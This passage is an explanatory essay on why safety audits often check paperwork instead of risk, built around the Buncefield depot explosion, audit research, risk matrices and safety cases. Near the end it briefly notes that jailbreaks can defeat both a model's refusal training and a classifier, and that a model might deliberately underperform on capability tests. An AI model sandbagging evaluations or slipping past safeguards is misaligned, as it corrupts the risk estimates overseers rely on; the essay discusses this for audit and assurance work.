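# Auditing for Risk Reduction Rather Than Risk Documentation

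## What an audit can check

An audit is an examination of an organisation against stated criteria by someone not responsible for the work examined. Companies commission audits of their accounts, factories, data security and, more recently, AI systems. People who rely on a safety audit mostly want to know whether some harm has become less likely. Many audits check only whether the organisation has the policies, plans and records that a standard requires. An organisation can pass such an audit while the danger remains unchanged, and the 2005 explosion at an English fuel depot is a well-documented case.

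### The switch on Tank 912

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire stored petrol and aviation fuel that arrived by pipeline. Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), a joint venture of Total and Chevron, operated part of the depot, and Total's staff ran that part day to day. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into HOSL's Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3.05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. The control-room screen kept showing the same level as the tank filled, and three alarms that depended on the gauge stayed silent. The supervisors relied on those alarms, so nothing prompted them to step in.

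The tank had a high-level switch for this situation, set above the alarm levels and independent of the gauge. If the tank's floating lid reached it, the switch should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after six o'clock. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. Five companies later had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

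The switch failed because it lacked a padlock, according to *Buncefield*, published in February 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority (the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, acting jointly as the regulator of major accident hazards). The manufacturer had given the switch a lever so that staff could test it without overfilling the tank. With the lever horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, just as a rising lid would. The lowered position was useful only on switches installed to detect low levels, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. The padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, did not fit one, apparently because its staff thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. After periodic tests, the testers left the lever either down or free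 to fall.

The site did test its switch, but the testing left it disabled. The next test would probably not have revealed the fault, because the tester would start by raising the lever, which would take it out of the disabled position. The site could therefore have had truthful records of passed tests while the switch was disabled.

Outside auditors who visited the site advised in 2004 that the people who manage contractors should be competent to do so, to a level that depends on the risk of the contract. This advice was directly relevant to Motherwell, but the Competent Authority found that HOSL seems to have done little or nothing about it. Although the auditors had raised this issue, the Competent Authority harshly criticised the auditing and monitoring overall for concentrating on whether a system was in place. It said the audits had not tested the quality of the systems and "did not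 check whether they were being used or were effective".

Parts of the written systems were quite good. Total's head office had sent the site a Loss Control Manual, and the Competent Authority thought the explosion might well not have happened if the site had put it into practice. In the safety report it submitted, as the law required, HOSL committed to a formal review whenever it replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when the new switch was installed. A contractor had written the report, and HOSL's board, which met twice a year, never scrutinised it.

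The Competent Authority regulated the site it was judging, and its published summary does not show how thorough each audit was. But *The process safety audit*, a paper by Allford from the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, sets the authority's criticism beside similar findings by the Baker Panel, which examined BP's American refineries after an explosion at Texas City earlier in 2005. The panel found that BP's audits focused on compliance and on verifying that the required management systems existed. BP did not appear to use the audits to make sure that those systems delivered safety. American law also encourages a focus on compliance by requiring many hazardous plants to hold a compliance audit every three years. *Audit Process Safety for Compliance and Performance*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that a serious incident can still follow a good result.

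### Risk, control and assurance

Standards vocabularies often express risk as the consequences of an event combined with its likelihood, as in the entries collected by InterPARES Trust, a research project on records. At Tank 912, the risk was an overflow of petrol that might catch fire. A control is a measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe. The alarms and the switch were meant to make an overflow less likely. The bunds, walls meant to hold spilled fuel, were there to limit the damage from an overflow, but they leaked too. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are taken into account.

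Organisations usually track all this in a risk register, which lists each risk with its rating, its owner and the measures said to reduce it. Suppose a register had an entry for overfilling Tank 912 that credited the tank with a working gauge and a working independent switch. The residual risk would have looked low, but that assessment would have been wrong from the first time the lever dropped.

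The terms inspection, evaluation, audit and assurance overlap in everyday use. An inspection looks at the thing itself at a particular moment, for instance to see whether the lever has a padlock on it. An evaluation measures how something performs, which in AI mostly means what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit may draw on inspections and evaluations, but it examines an organisation against criteria fixed in advance. All of these should produce assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves.

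### Five questions to ask of a control

The regulator's complaint about the Buncefield audits can be broken into five audit questions. Applied to the high-level switch, they have rather different answers.

- Is the control written down? Broadly, yes. The site had a manual, a safety report and a periodic test of the switch, although its list of safety-critical parts was inaccurate.
- Would it work as designed? Yes, provided that someone fitted the padlock. The design was still poor, because it included a position that did nothing on this tank except disable the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin to block it.
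- Is it in place? The switch was and the padlock was not. Earlier, from April to July 2004, the site had kept Tank 912 in use while knowing that the previous switch did not work.
- Does it work under realistic challenge? No. The routine test showed that the alarm circuit responded to the lever. It did not show that the switch, in the state in which the tester left it, would respond to a rising lid.
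- Is the risk lower because of it? Hardly, for as long as the lever was down. The risk may even have been higher than with no switch at all, if anyone relied on it to make up for the bad gauge.

Other audit schemes also proceed in levels, but they differ in how far they go. *Auditing in Four Levels to Assure Completeness* (2009), a conference paper on process safety, starts with senior management's acknowledgement of the rules, moves on to procedures and then to evidence of compliance, and ends with confirmation that systems are in place and working as intended. The American standards agency NIST goes a little further. When it announced a draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits" but should determine whether controls are implemented correctly,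 operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. However, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* ties that outcome to meeting the security and privacy requirements. Showing that meeting those requirements makes a harm less likely takes separate evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Auditors have a handful of ways to find things out. The table is a rough guide to how far each of them goes.

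| Evidence | Written down? | Would work as designed? | In place? | Works under challenge? | Risk lower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Yes | Partly, if it gives the reasoning | Only as a claim | Only as a claim | Only as a claim |
| Interview | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Inspection | No | Partly | Yes, on that day | No | No |
| Test | No | Partly | Yes, for the items tested | Yes, for the conditions tried | Partly |
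| Outcome data | No | No | No | Partly | Yes, with the right data and a fair comparison |

Interviews can reveal what nobody has recorded. Buncefield's supervisors knew that the gauge was unreliable, and one of them had asked for a back-up switch. They also used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, a detail that should concern an auditor. But people can only report what they believe. The control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close all the tank valves, but no one had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

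An inspector might have spotted the dead button or the missing padlock, but only if they knew what the padlock was for. It seems that nobody at Motherwell did. An inspector who didn't know either would have seen a lever on a switch and moved on.

Tests come closer to showing whether a control works. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST guide for organisations that hold sensitive government information, defines a test as exercising the thing under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. For a rule that only certain staff may hold administrator accounts, for example, the assessor can examine the access policy and the list of accounts, interview the system administrators, and test the mechanism that enforces the limit. In Allford's account of process safety, the conventional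 methods are studying documents, observing activity or inspecting plant, and interviewing staff. All but one of the large multinationals that answered the European Process Safety Centre's survey used all of these, and testing was not on the list. It also matters who runs the test, because an auditor who reads the record of a test the site ran earlier is only studying a document.

To answer the last question, whether the risk fell, an auditor needs data on what happened. Disasters are too rare to count at a single site, so the useful data usually cover smaller events that come before them. At Buncefield the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the highest of the gauge's alarms. The Competent Authority thought that a few fairly simple indicators would have alerted management. The indicators also have to measure the right kind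 of harm. HOSL's safety system leaned towards personal safety, the protection of individual workers from everyday accidents, and a good record on that is little help in predicting whether a tank will overflow.

### What documents are for

Buncefield had too little of some kinds of paperwork. The written procedures for filling a tank gave no guidance on whether staff could ever deliberately fill one past the high-level alarm, so each of the eight supervisors used the alarms in their own way. No formal contract spelled out what safety-critical work required of Motherwell. Supervisors did not use the electronic defect log properly, so the Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

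A document preserves the reasoning behind a control. That reasoning was missing here, and a clear instruction from the manufacturer on why the padlock mattered might have prevented the incident. Documents also make a named person responsible for a control such as the lever, and they make later checks possible, since an auditor can compare practice with what was promised only if someone wrote the promise down. Writing a document can itself be a check. The Competent Authority told operators that a safety report is not a chore to satisfy the regulator, and it considered that HOSL had missed an ideal opportunity to look critically at its own arrangements. Problems start when an auditor checks only that the document exists.

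### Who the audit is for

An audit involves the organisation audited, the auditor, and those who rely on the report. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. *The five elements*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. Otherwise the organisation would only be reassuring itself.

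All three can exist with only one organisation under examination. In an internal audit, employees or a hired firm examine management's work on behalf of the board. In a third-party audit, an outside body does the examining, and regulators, customers or the public may rely on its findings. Second-party assessment, typically a customer checking a supplier, falls between the two. Internal auditors know where to look, and Allford reports that more than half of the companies surveyed used only their own staff from other sites. Allford also warns that such auditors may identify too closely with the facility and share its blind spots. An outsider is less likely to do so, but has to learn the plant from scratch, often from documents the plant provides. Neither arrangement determines which of the five questions the auditor will ask.

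Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face this choice because laws and voluntary commitments have begun to call for outside auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, developers were already paying outside bodies to evaluate particular model capabilities and safeguards, and held ordinary security certificates. There was little evidence that assurance covered their governance, their organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. A safety framework is much like Total's Loss Control Manual. An auditor can read it, confirm that the safety committee has met and the register is up to date, and still not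 know whether the filter for dangerous requests would stop a user determined to get past it.

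## How audits come to reward paperwork

Audits can come to focus on paperwork without anyone deciding that the hazard doesn't matter. Documents are the easiest thing for an auditor to examine, and organisations have their own reasons to produce plenty of them. An auditor who confirms that a safety committee has met and that its register is up to date may be careful, honest and doing what the client asked for.

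### Why auditors end up with documents

An auditor might have two days on a large construction site. To find out whether people on foot stay clear of the excavators, the auditor has to watch the excavators more than once and know the work well enough to see what is going wrong. The site's vehicle management plan takes perhaps an hour to read, and the site can email it beforehand. Ben Hutchinson, an Australian safety practitioner whose doctoral research is about audits, told Kell in a 2025 podcast interview, *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, that auditors feel trapped because they might get only two days and do not know the work intimately.

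Documents are also easy to compare. A company with forty sites can ask each for the same plan, score the plans and rank the sites, whereas ranking forty crews by how they would handle a gas leak would take forty exercises. Raising the score then becomes a goal. In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), Blewett and O'Keeffe list this as one failure of health and safety audits, along with paperwork produced for the audit's sake, too little participation by workers, confused criteria, and auditors who lack independence or skill. They also argue that auditing safety management systems has become a ritual.

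Auditors' own record-keeping also favors paperwork. Auditors who follow ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing management systems, document how they obtained and judged their evidence. Someone, such as their own firm or a court, may later ask to see that evidence. A signed emergency plan will satisfy such a request, but a note that the crew seemed to know what they were doing probably won't, even if that was the most important thing the auditor learned.

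Auditors who review the work of safety inspectors are even further from the hazard. In July 2025 the California State Auditor criticised Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, for not always documenting that employers had dealt with the hazards it cited them for. The criticism is fair, because without that record a reader of the file can't tell whether the hazard was fixed. But an agency could answer the criticism by improving its forms instead of its follow-up visits.

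The best-known account of how this kind of checking spread comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997) describe how audits moved beyond company accounts into British hospitals, universities and elsewhere. Governments let organisations design their own controls and in return wanted proof that the controls existed. Auditors could rarely observe the work itself on that scale, so they examined the organisation's system for controlling it. Power called this the control of control. To be auditable, the organisation had to produce the records that such an examination needs.

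Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. An organisation might set up a compliance office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or staff might organise their work around the audit's categories and come to value whatever the auditors count. Power was interpreting institutions rather than measuring outcomes, so his books explain why an audit would come to focus on records but not how often this happens.

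### Why organisations supply them

Organisations would write many of these documents even if no auditor asked. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the departments, job titles and procedures that people around them regard as proper, whether or not these help with the work. Insurers, customers and regulators can see that a firm has a risk committee but can't see the condition of its valves. The committee makes the firm look legitimate, which helps it get money and contracts.

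Meyer and Rowan observed that when an organisation's official structure gets in the way of its work, the organisation tends to keep the two apart. It also avoids inspecting the work too closely, because that would expose the gap between the two. A hospital in this position will count the patients it has treated rather than those it has cured.

Sociologists call this gap decoupling. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two kinds:

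- Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what the organisation has adopted and what it does. The manual requires a review of every new safety switch, and nobody holds one.
- Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what the organisation does and what that is supposed to achieve. At Buncefield, the testers did test the switch, and they left it disabled.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools also allows means–ends decoupling, since it requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit but not to act on bad ones. Bromley and Powell expected this kind of decoupling to become more common as outside scrutiny grows, because organisations under scrutiny do implement what they announce. A stricter compliance audit can therefore get a firm to follow its own policy, but the firm may then put more effort into a practice that doesn't reduce the danger.

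A client may refuse to let a building contractor start work until the contractor has submitted an emergency response plan. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) call a document like this, which allows work to begin, an enabling device. Work can start whether the contractor thought hard about emergencies while writing the plan or just changed the name on an old one. The paper, which is theoretical, argues that such documents can increase risk. A written plan makes assumptions look more solid than they are, lets people feel that they have solved a problem when they haven't, and may eventually lead managers to manage the plan instead of the hazard.

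In his interview with Kell, Hutchinson gave the example of the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where 29 men died after an explosion in 2010. The mine had a ventilation plan that listed sensible controls and supposedly followed the best international standards. The plan could not work in practice, but a manager who knew about it had less reason to worry about gas. The Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, criticised the aircraft's safety case on similar grounds.

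Documents also pile up. Rae and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, forms and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. *How to reduce safety clutter*, a Safety Labs by Slice interview with Rae, opens with the example of filling in a checklist to show that you have completed all your other checklists. Adding a form after an accident or a bad audit is easy and looks responsible. Anyone who proposes removing one risks blame for the next accident, so most forms stay.

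### A small model of the trade-off

So far this suggests that document audits waste effort. A well-known model in economics suggests that, under fairly clear conditions, they could also make a site more dangerous.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

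A stripped-down version fits audits. A firm chooses how much effort to put into documents, d, and how much to put into keeping its controls working, c. Neither can fall below zero. The firm maximises:

ad + bc + vc − (d² + c²)/2 − kdc

Here a is the audit's reward for each unit of document effort, which might be a pass, a better score or a contract, and b is its reward for each unit of control effort. The firm's own motive for controlling the hazard is v. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. If k in the final term is above zero, work on documents makes work on controls harder, for instance because the same engineers have to do both.

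The firm adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For documents, that happens when a = d + kc. For controls, it happens when b + v = c + kd. Solving the two equations together gives:

d = (a − k(b + v)) / (1 − k²)

c = (b + v − ka) / (1 − k²)

These formulas hold if k is between −1 and 1 and neither gives a negative number. If the formula for d gives a negative number, the firm does no document work and sets c equal to b + v.

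The table shows some results when the firm's own motive, v, is 0.4.

| Situation | a | b | k | Document effort d | Control effort c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Document-only audit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Audit that rewards working controls equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Document-only audit with double the reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
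| Document-only audit, tasks independent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No audit, documents help controls | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Document-only audit, documents help controls | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With k at 0.5, the document-only audit raises the firm's total effort from 0.40 to 0.53 and cuts its control effort by a third. If control effort reduces risk, the firm is working more but is less safe. Doubling the reward for documents drives control effort to zero. If a stays at 0.4, however, a fairly small reward for working controls (b = 0.1) brings control effort back to 0.40.

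The result depends on k. If the two tasks don't compete, a document-only audit doesn't change the effort that goes into controls. This might happen at a large firm where the compliance office writes everything and the engineers never see it. The audit then wastes money but does no harm. If documents make controls easier to maintain, k is negative and the document-only audit improves safety. A clear instruction about the padlock at Buncefield would have been such a document. A third copy of the same risk assessment, reformatted for a third client, is more likely to take time away from the controls. An auditor should therefore ask which documents the staff use when they work on a control, and give less weight to the rest.

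The model makes other assumptions that don't hold in real audits. It gives documents no value except through k, so the firm writes none when the audit rewards both tasks equally. It also assumes the auditor observes both kinds of effort without error, but real firms can fake documents and prepare for tests of their controls. The model holds v fixed as well. If managers take a good audit result as proof that the site is safe, v falls, and control effort can drop even when the tasks don't compete. An audit that alarms the board could have the opposite effect. Finally, c measures effort, so a firm can score well on c by working hard on a control that does nothing.

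Holmström and Milgrom's model includes measurement error and an employee who dislikes risk. In the model, when an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the rewards for tasks that are easy to measure. An audit sponsor who can't afford to test the controls should therefore at least avoid attaching large rewards to the documents.

### What happens in real safety audits

The model doesn't show how real auditors behave. The most direct evidence of their behaviour comes from *Audit masquerade* (2024), in which Hutchinson and his co-authors Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, examined 327 corrective actions from one large organisation's internal audits. A corrective action is what the site has to do about a finding, so together the actions show what the audits set out to change. The Safety of Work, a podcast that discussed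 the paper with Hutchinson, describes the connection between the audits and physical safety improvements as weak.

Hutchinson went into more detail with Kell. The auditors were very good at checking whether a plan existed and had been signed recently, but their recommendations were often superficial. Even audits meant to cover the controls on major risks almost never dealt directly with the source of harm. For example, the auditors looked at the vehicle management plan if the hazard was a vehicle hitting someone, and at the permit for working at height if it was a fall.

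The findings come from a single organisation, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Some auditors also object that watching people work is not their job, because companies have inspections and observations for that. Hutchinson accepts this as long as everyone understands the limits of an audit. He suggests asking a company's directors what they think its audits do. They are probably right if they say the audits check compliance with the company's documented system, but if they believe the audits also test whether the system works, someone needs to find out whether that is true. He still thinks audits bring a net benefit, though not necessarily the one people expect.

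The second 2024 study looks at audits that came before disasters. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 major accident reports. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe what could have happened but didn't, such as an audit catching a fault in time. These statements yielded nine kinds of audit failure, in four groups:

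- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, so nobody gained an accurate understanding of it.
- Audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- Issues were poorly managed, with confusion about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to what mattered. They neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork over operations, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance, which the paper calls "failing silently".

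Paperwork is only part of this list. An auditor who stopped reading documents could still misjudge a threat or find that nobody acted on a good recommendation, as happened with the advice about contractors at Buncefield.

The 44 accident reports are useful as a catalogue of ways audits fail, but they can't show how often audits fail. Investigators write accident reports knowing which fault turned out to matter, while the auditor had to pick it out from many others. Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, list this "retrospective fallacy" among the issues that keep the wider debate about technological disasters unsettled. When an audit prevents an explosion, there is also no accident report to record it. And Hutchinson told Kell that very few of the thousands of investigations he went through mentioned audits. He could not tell whether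 audits had played no part in the others or the investigators hadn't thought to look.

One way to avoid the hindsight problem is to watch ordinary audits. Bjelle and Sydnes did this on a small scale in Norway for *Auditing Industrial Safety Management* (2019). Norwegian firms with 40 or more employees in certain industries must be able to handle fires, injuries and toxic leaks until the public emergency services arrive. The Norwegian Industrial Safety Organisation (NSO) audits these firms. In early 2016, Bjelle interviewed three NSO auditors and ten employees at three firms, and observed one audit at each firm.

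The same auditor conducted each audit, using documents, interviews and a site inspection but no live exercise. The auditor spent most of the interview time with managers, and the conversation was mainly about formal documentation.

The firms relied mostly on experience. New workers learned from older ones, and crews sometimes agreed on changes aloud without writing them down. Two of the firms had no contingency plan for industrial safety, and the third struggled to show that it had updated its plan within the past year. All three therefore received findings about their documentation, which the regulations justified. But the audits could not establish whether any of the crews would cope with a fire. A crew can pass or fail this kind of audit because of its plan, regardless of how capable it is. The study did not test the crews either, so their confidence in themselves may have been misplaced.

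People at two of the firms admitted to previously showing auditors false documents, including contingency plans. One said that operative capacity mattered, "not fancy documents". Staff who see the paperwork this way may not feel that they are hiding a danger when they fake it.

Bjelle and Sydnes also report evidence more favourable to the auditors. In 2015, NSO's 262 planned inspections produced 291 formal findings. Exercises were the largest category, at 29%, while risk assessments and contingency plans accounted for 15% each. One auditor said he made sure the emergency crew had training, equipment and time for exercises before looking at anything higher up, and he used the documents to see where the problems might be. Most employees thought findings could help, provided they concerned real preparedness, although one suspected the auditor of trying to sell NSO's courses.

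There was also evidence from real incidents, independent of paperwork. In the same year, 269 firms used their emergency arrangements in 848 incidents, and the arrangements reportedly limited the consequences in 565 of them. An auditor could ask what happened in the other 283.

McEwen (2024) interviewed staff and leaders in disability services and similarly concluded that paperwork compliance may be allowing poor care, abuse and neglect to go undetected. One quality manager said it was important to engage with service users who communicate non-verbally, because what staff write down may turn out to be wrong.

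Visiting in person doesn't fully solve this. Hutchinson told Kell that auditors he interviewed for a later study described sites putting on a show for the day. Some companies choose what the auditor will see, and work stops at some sites on the day of the visit. The auditors sometimes had to accept that a site technically had what they were looking for, even though they knew something was not quite right. In *Now playing*, Dekker (2025) applies the term "safety theater" more widely, to safety management that puts appearances ahead of real safety.

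### Signs of a paperwork audit

A reader can often recognise a paperwork audit from its report and list of follow-up actions. The signs below are rules of thumb drawn from the studies and arguments above. Any one may have an innocent explanation, but several together should worry anyone who relies on the audit.

- The site closes findings by editing documents. For each closed finding, ask what is now different for the person or thing that the control is supposed to stop. If an auditor finds that users can get past an AI developer's filter, and the developer responds by revising its filter policy, users can still get past the filter. The follow-up procedure may encourage this. NSO's auditors usually ask for documentation of the proposed corrective action and return within a year only in serious cases.
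- The findings are about plans, permits and registers. Count how many of them mention a machine, a piece of software or something that people do. In an audit of vehicle safety, at least some should mention vehicles.
- The list of interviewees consists mostly of managers, with few of the people who operate the control or would have to respond if it failed.
- The organisation chose the day, the location and the sample. An auditor who had a free hand will usually say how they picked what to look at.
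- The evidence would fit another company just as well. Try replacing the company's name in its emergency plan. If nothing else needs to change, the plan probably has little to do with this site's hazards.
- The report praises a control without describing any attempt to make it fail. Look for the conditions the auditor tried and what happened. "Procedure in place and reviewed annually" describes neither.
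- People keep getting hurt at sites with good audit results. Hummerdal, in *Safety Audits Differently*, reports hearing this complaint from people in the industry. A run of bad luck is possible, but the auditor should be able to say whether the audit covered the controls that failed.
- The board describes a different audit from the one it paid for. Compare what the directors think the auditor tested with the scope section of the report, which may say only that the auditor reviewed the management system for conformity.

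## Turning a risk register entry into a testable claim

To find out whether a risk is lower, an auditor needs a statement about that risk that could be false. A risk register appears to contain such statements. A typical entry lists a high likelihood, a control that is in place, and a low residual risk.

### Why the usual entry can't be tested

Suppose a fuel depot's register rates the likelihood of overfilling a tank as "high" without a control and "low" with it. If the tank overflows twice in a year, the site manager can say that two is low, given how likely an overflow was to begin with. If the tank doesn't overflow, the manager can credit the control, although the tank may never have come close to full. Neither result can show that the entry is wrong, because nobody wrote down what "high" and "low" meant or what would have happened without the control.

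Expressing likelihood in numbers would make an entry easier to test, and some organisations already allow it. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives examples of likelihood expressed in words, such as "remote", and as ranges of annual probability. Counting incidents across enough sites and years can show that a range is wrong, which it can't do for a word like "remote".

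Vague entries can also be useful to the people who write them. Power (2016), in *The artefacts of risk management*, compares the register with a surgeon's checklist, which surgeons follow during an operation to make mistakes less likely. A register serves partly to manage a risk and partly to show other people that the risk has been managed. Anyone writing mainly for those other people has good reason to prefer an entry that no later event can contradict. Power mentions many studies suggesting that people in organisations work as hard at protecting themselves with defensible audit trails as they do at managing the risk, and that this may make the overall risk worse. He isn't trying to debunk registers, and he treats the conditions under which this happens as a matter for research.

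The ratings themselves often come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label such as "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had rigorously checked whether matrices improve decisions, and examined their mathematical faults. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks:

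- One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. That makes 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds.
- The other spills 10 pounds once a week.

Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the top frequency rating. The ounce-sized spill's severity would be negligible, so its overall risk would be rated medium, while the 10-pound spill would be rated high. A manager who followed the matrix would fix the 10-pound leak first, even though it is the smaller leak in total.

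Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the severe harms are rare and the frequent ones mild. That pattern is common, because people work hardest to prevent the severe harms. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to test a matrix on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood. The infections rated medium carried more calculated risk than those rated low. Reversals of this order appeared only when the researchers added invented data points that followed the same trend, so they advise against abandoning matrices altogether. However, the "low" category covered a 1,000-fold range of risk.

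That range is a serious problem for an auditor who treats a change of colour as evidence. A control could make a risk 500 times smaller without moving it out of the green cells. Another control might do almost nothing and still turn an amber entry green, because the risk was close to the boundary.

### The parts of a testable claim

A claim that an auditor can test has five parts:

- The harm, described as an event that someone could observe.
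- The baseline, which is how often the harm would happen without the control.
- The size of the reduction that the organisation claims for the control.
- The population and period, meaning which tanks, users or deliveries the claim covers, and for how long.
- The result that would refute the claim, written down before anyone runs the test.

The table applies this to the high-level switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield, where the gauge had been sticking at a rate of roughly 50 times a year. The other numbers are invented, and are based on the assumption that one in 25 of these failures happens during a delivery and nobody notices before the tank is full.

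| Part | Claim about the switch on Tank 912 |
|---|---|
| Harm | Petrol escapes through the roof vents during a delivery |
| Baseline | About two escapes a year without the switch |
| Reduction | The switch prevents at least 95% of them, leaving about one escape in ten years |
| Population and period | Every delivery to Tank 912, on all shifts, from January to December |
| Refuting result | The pipeline valves stay open in three or more of 20 trials spread over the year |

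If the switch really works 95% of the time, about 8% of such sets of trials would still have three or more failures by chance. The site might prefer a stricter or looser limit, but it should choose one in advance. A single escape during the year should also lead the site to re-examine the claim, since the chance of one would be only about one in ten if the claim were true.

The trials have to resemble the real event, so each should begin with the lever wherever the last tester left it and move the switch as a rising lid would. Someone would have to work out how to do that without overfilling a tank. The trials also need to be spread across maintenance visits, because 20 trials in one afternoon would all follow the same visit and reveal little about the next visit.

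The baseline matters as much as the switch, because a percentage alone can make a control look important when it prevents few incidents. If the site repaired the gauge so that it stuck only once a year, the switch would still prevent 95% of escapes, but there would be very few to prevent.

Some organisations use a control's type to estimate how much it will reduce risk. Safety specialists often use a "hierarchy of controls", which ranks removing a hazard above engineering measures, and engineering measures above training and procedures. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) applied one such hierarchy to 42 controls planned by teams at four British hospitals. Thirty-five fell into the supposedly weak "administrative" class, which included training, new ways of organising notes and extra pharmacist hours on a ward.

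The researchers doubt that all 35 were weak, because training can be anything from a lecture to a realistic team simulation, and some administrative measures have worked very well elsewhere. They didn't measure whether these 42 controls reduced harm, so the study doesn't show that the 35 were strong either. They recommend asking how the control is supposed to act on the particular hazard. For the switch, the lid rises, the switch trips and the valves close, and an auditor can test each step.

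### How layers of control combine

Some claims are too demanding to test directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an American aviation rule requiring failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a single aircraft, that is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers instead combine several layers of control and estimate how often all of them would fail together.

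If two layers each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both layers 5% of the time, they fail together 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95% of the time, about six times as often.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
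| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The result changes only slightly if each layer's 10% failure rate already includes the shared cause. Two layers then fail together about 5.3% of the time.

Adding a third layer would reduce the joint failure rate from 6.0% to 5.1%. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce it to about 3.5%. A register encourages adding a layer, because the new layer appears in the list of controls, while a shared cause often has no entry of its own.

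At Buncefield, three alarms took their readings from the same gauge. A risk register that listed them as three separate layers of protection would have counted one layer three times. Power describes a similar mistake before the financial crisis. Most of the effort went into showing that each bank was solvent, on the assumption that sound banks made a sound system. The links between banks got much less attention.

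An AI developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request to get past safeguards. If one jailbreak defeats both the training and the classifier, the developer can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. An auditor can look for shared weaknesses by testing the safeguards together and asking the engineers what single event would disable more than one of them.

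Murray and colleagues suggest drawing a shared cause as a "parent" in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. They also describe a shared cause that could affect every risk estimate for an AI model. If testers don't bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the estimates that use those tests will be too low. They think the probability of this would matter more than any other number in the calculation.

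### Building a safety case

A single claim can stand on its own, but a claim about a whole system usually needs many smaller ones to support it. A safety case sets these out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone writing one for Tank 912 could proceed as follows:

1. State the main claim. Petrol will escape from the tank no more than once in ten years on average.
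2. Set out the argument by listing the smaller claims that would together make the main one true. The gauge sticks no more than 50 times a year, staff fail to notice in time on no more than one occasion in 25, the switch stops 95% of the remaining overflows, and no other route to an overflow matters.
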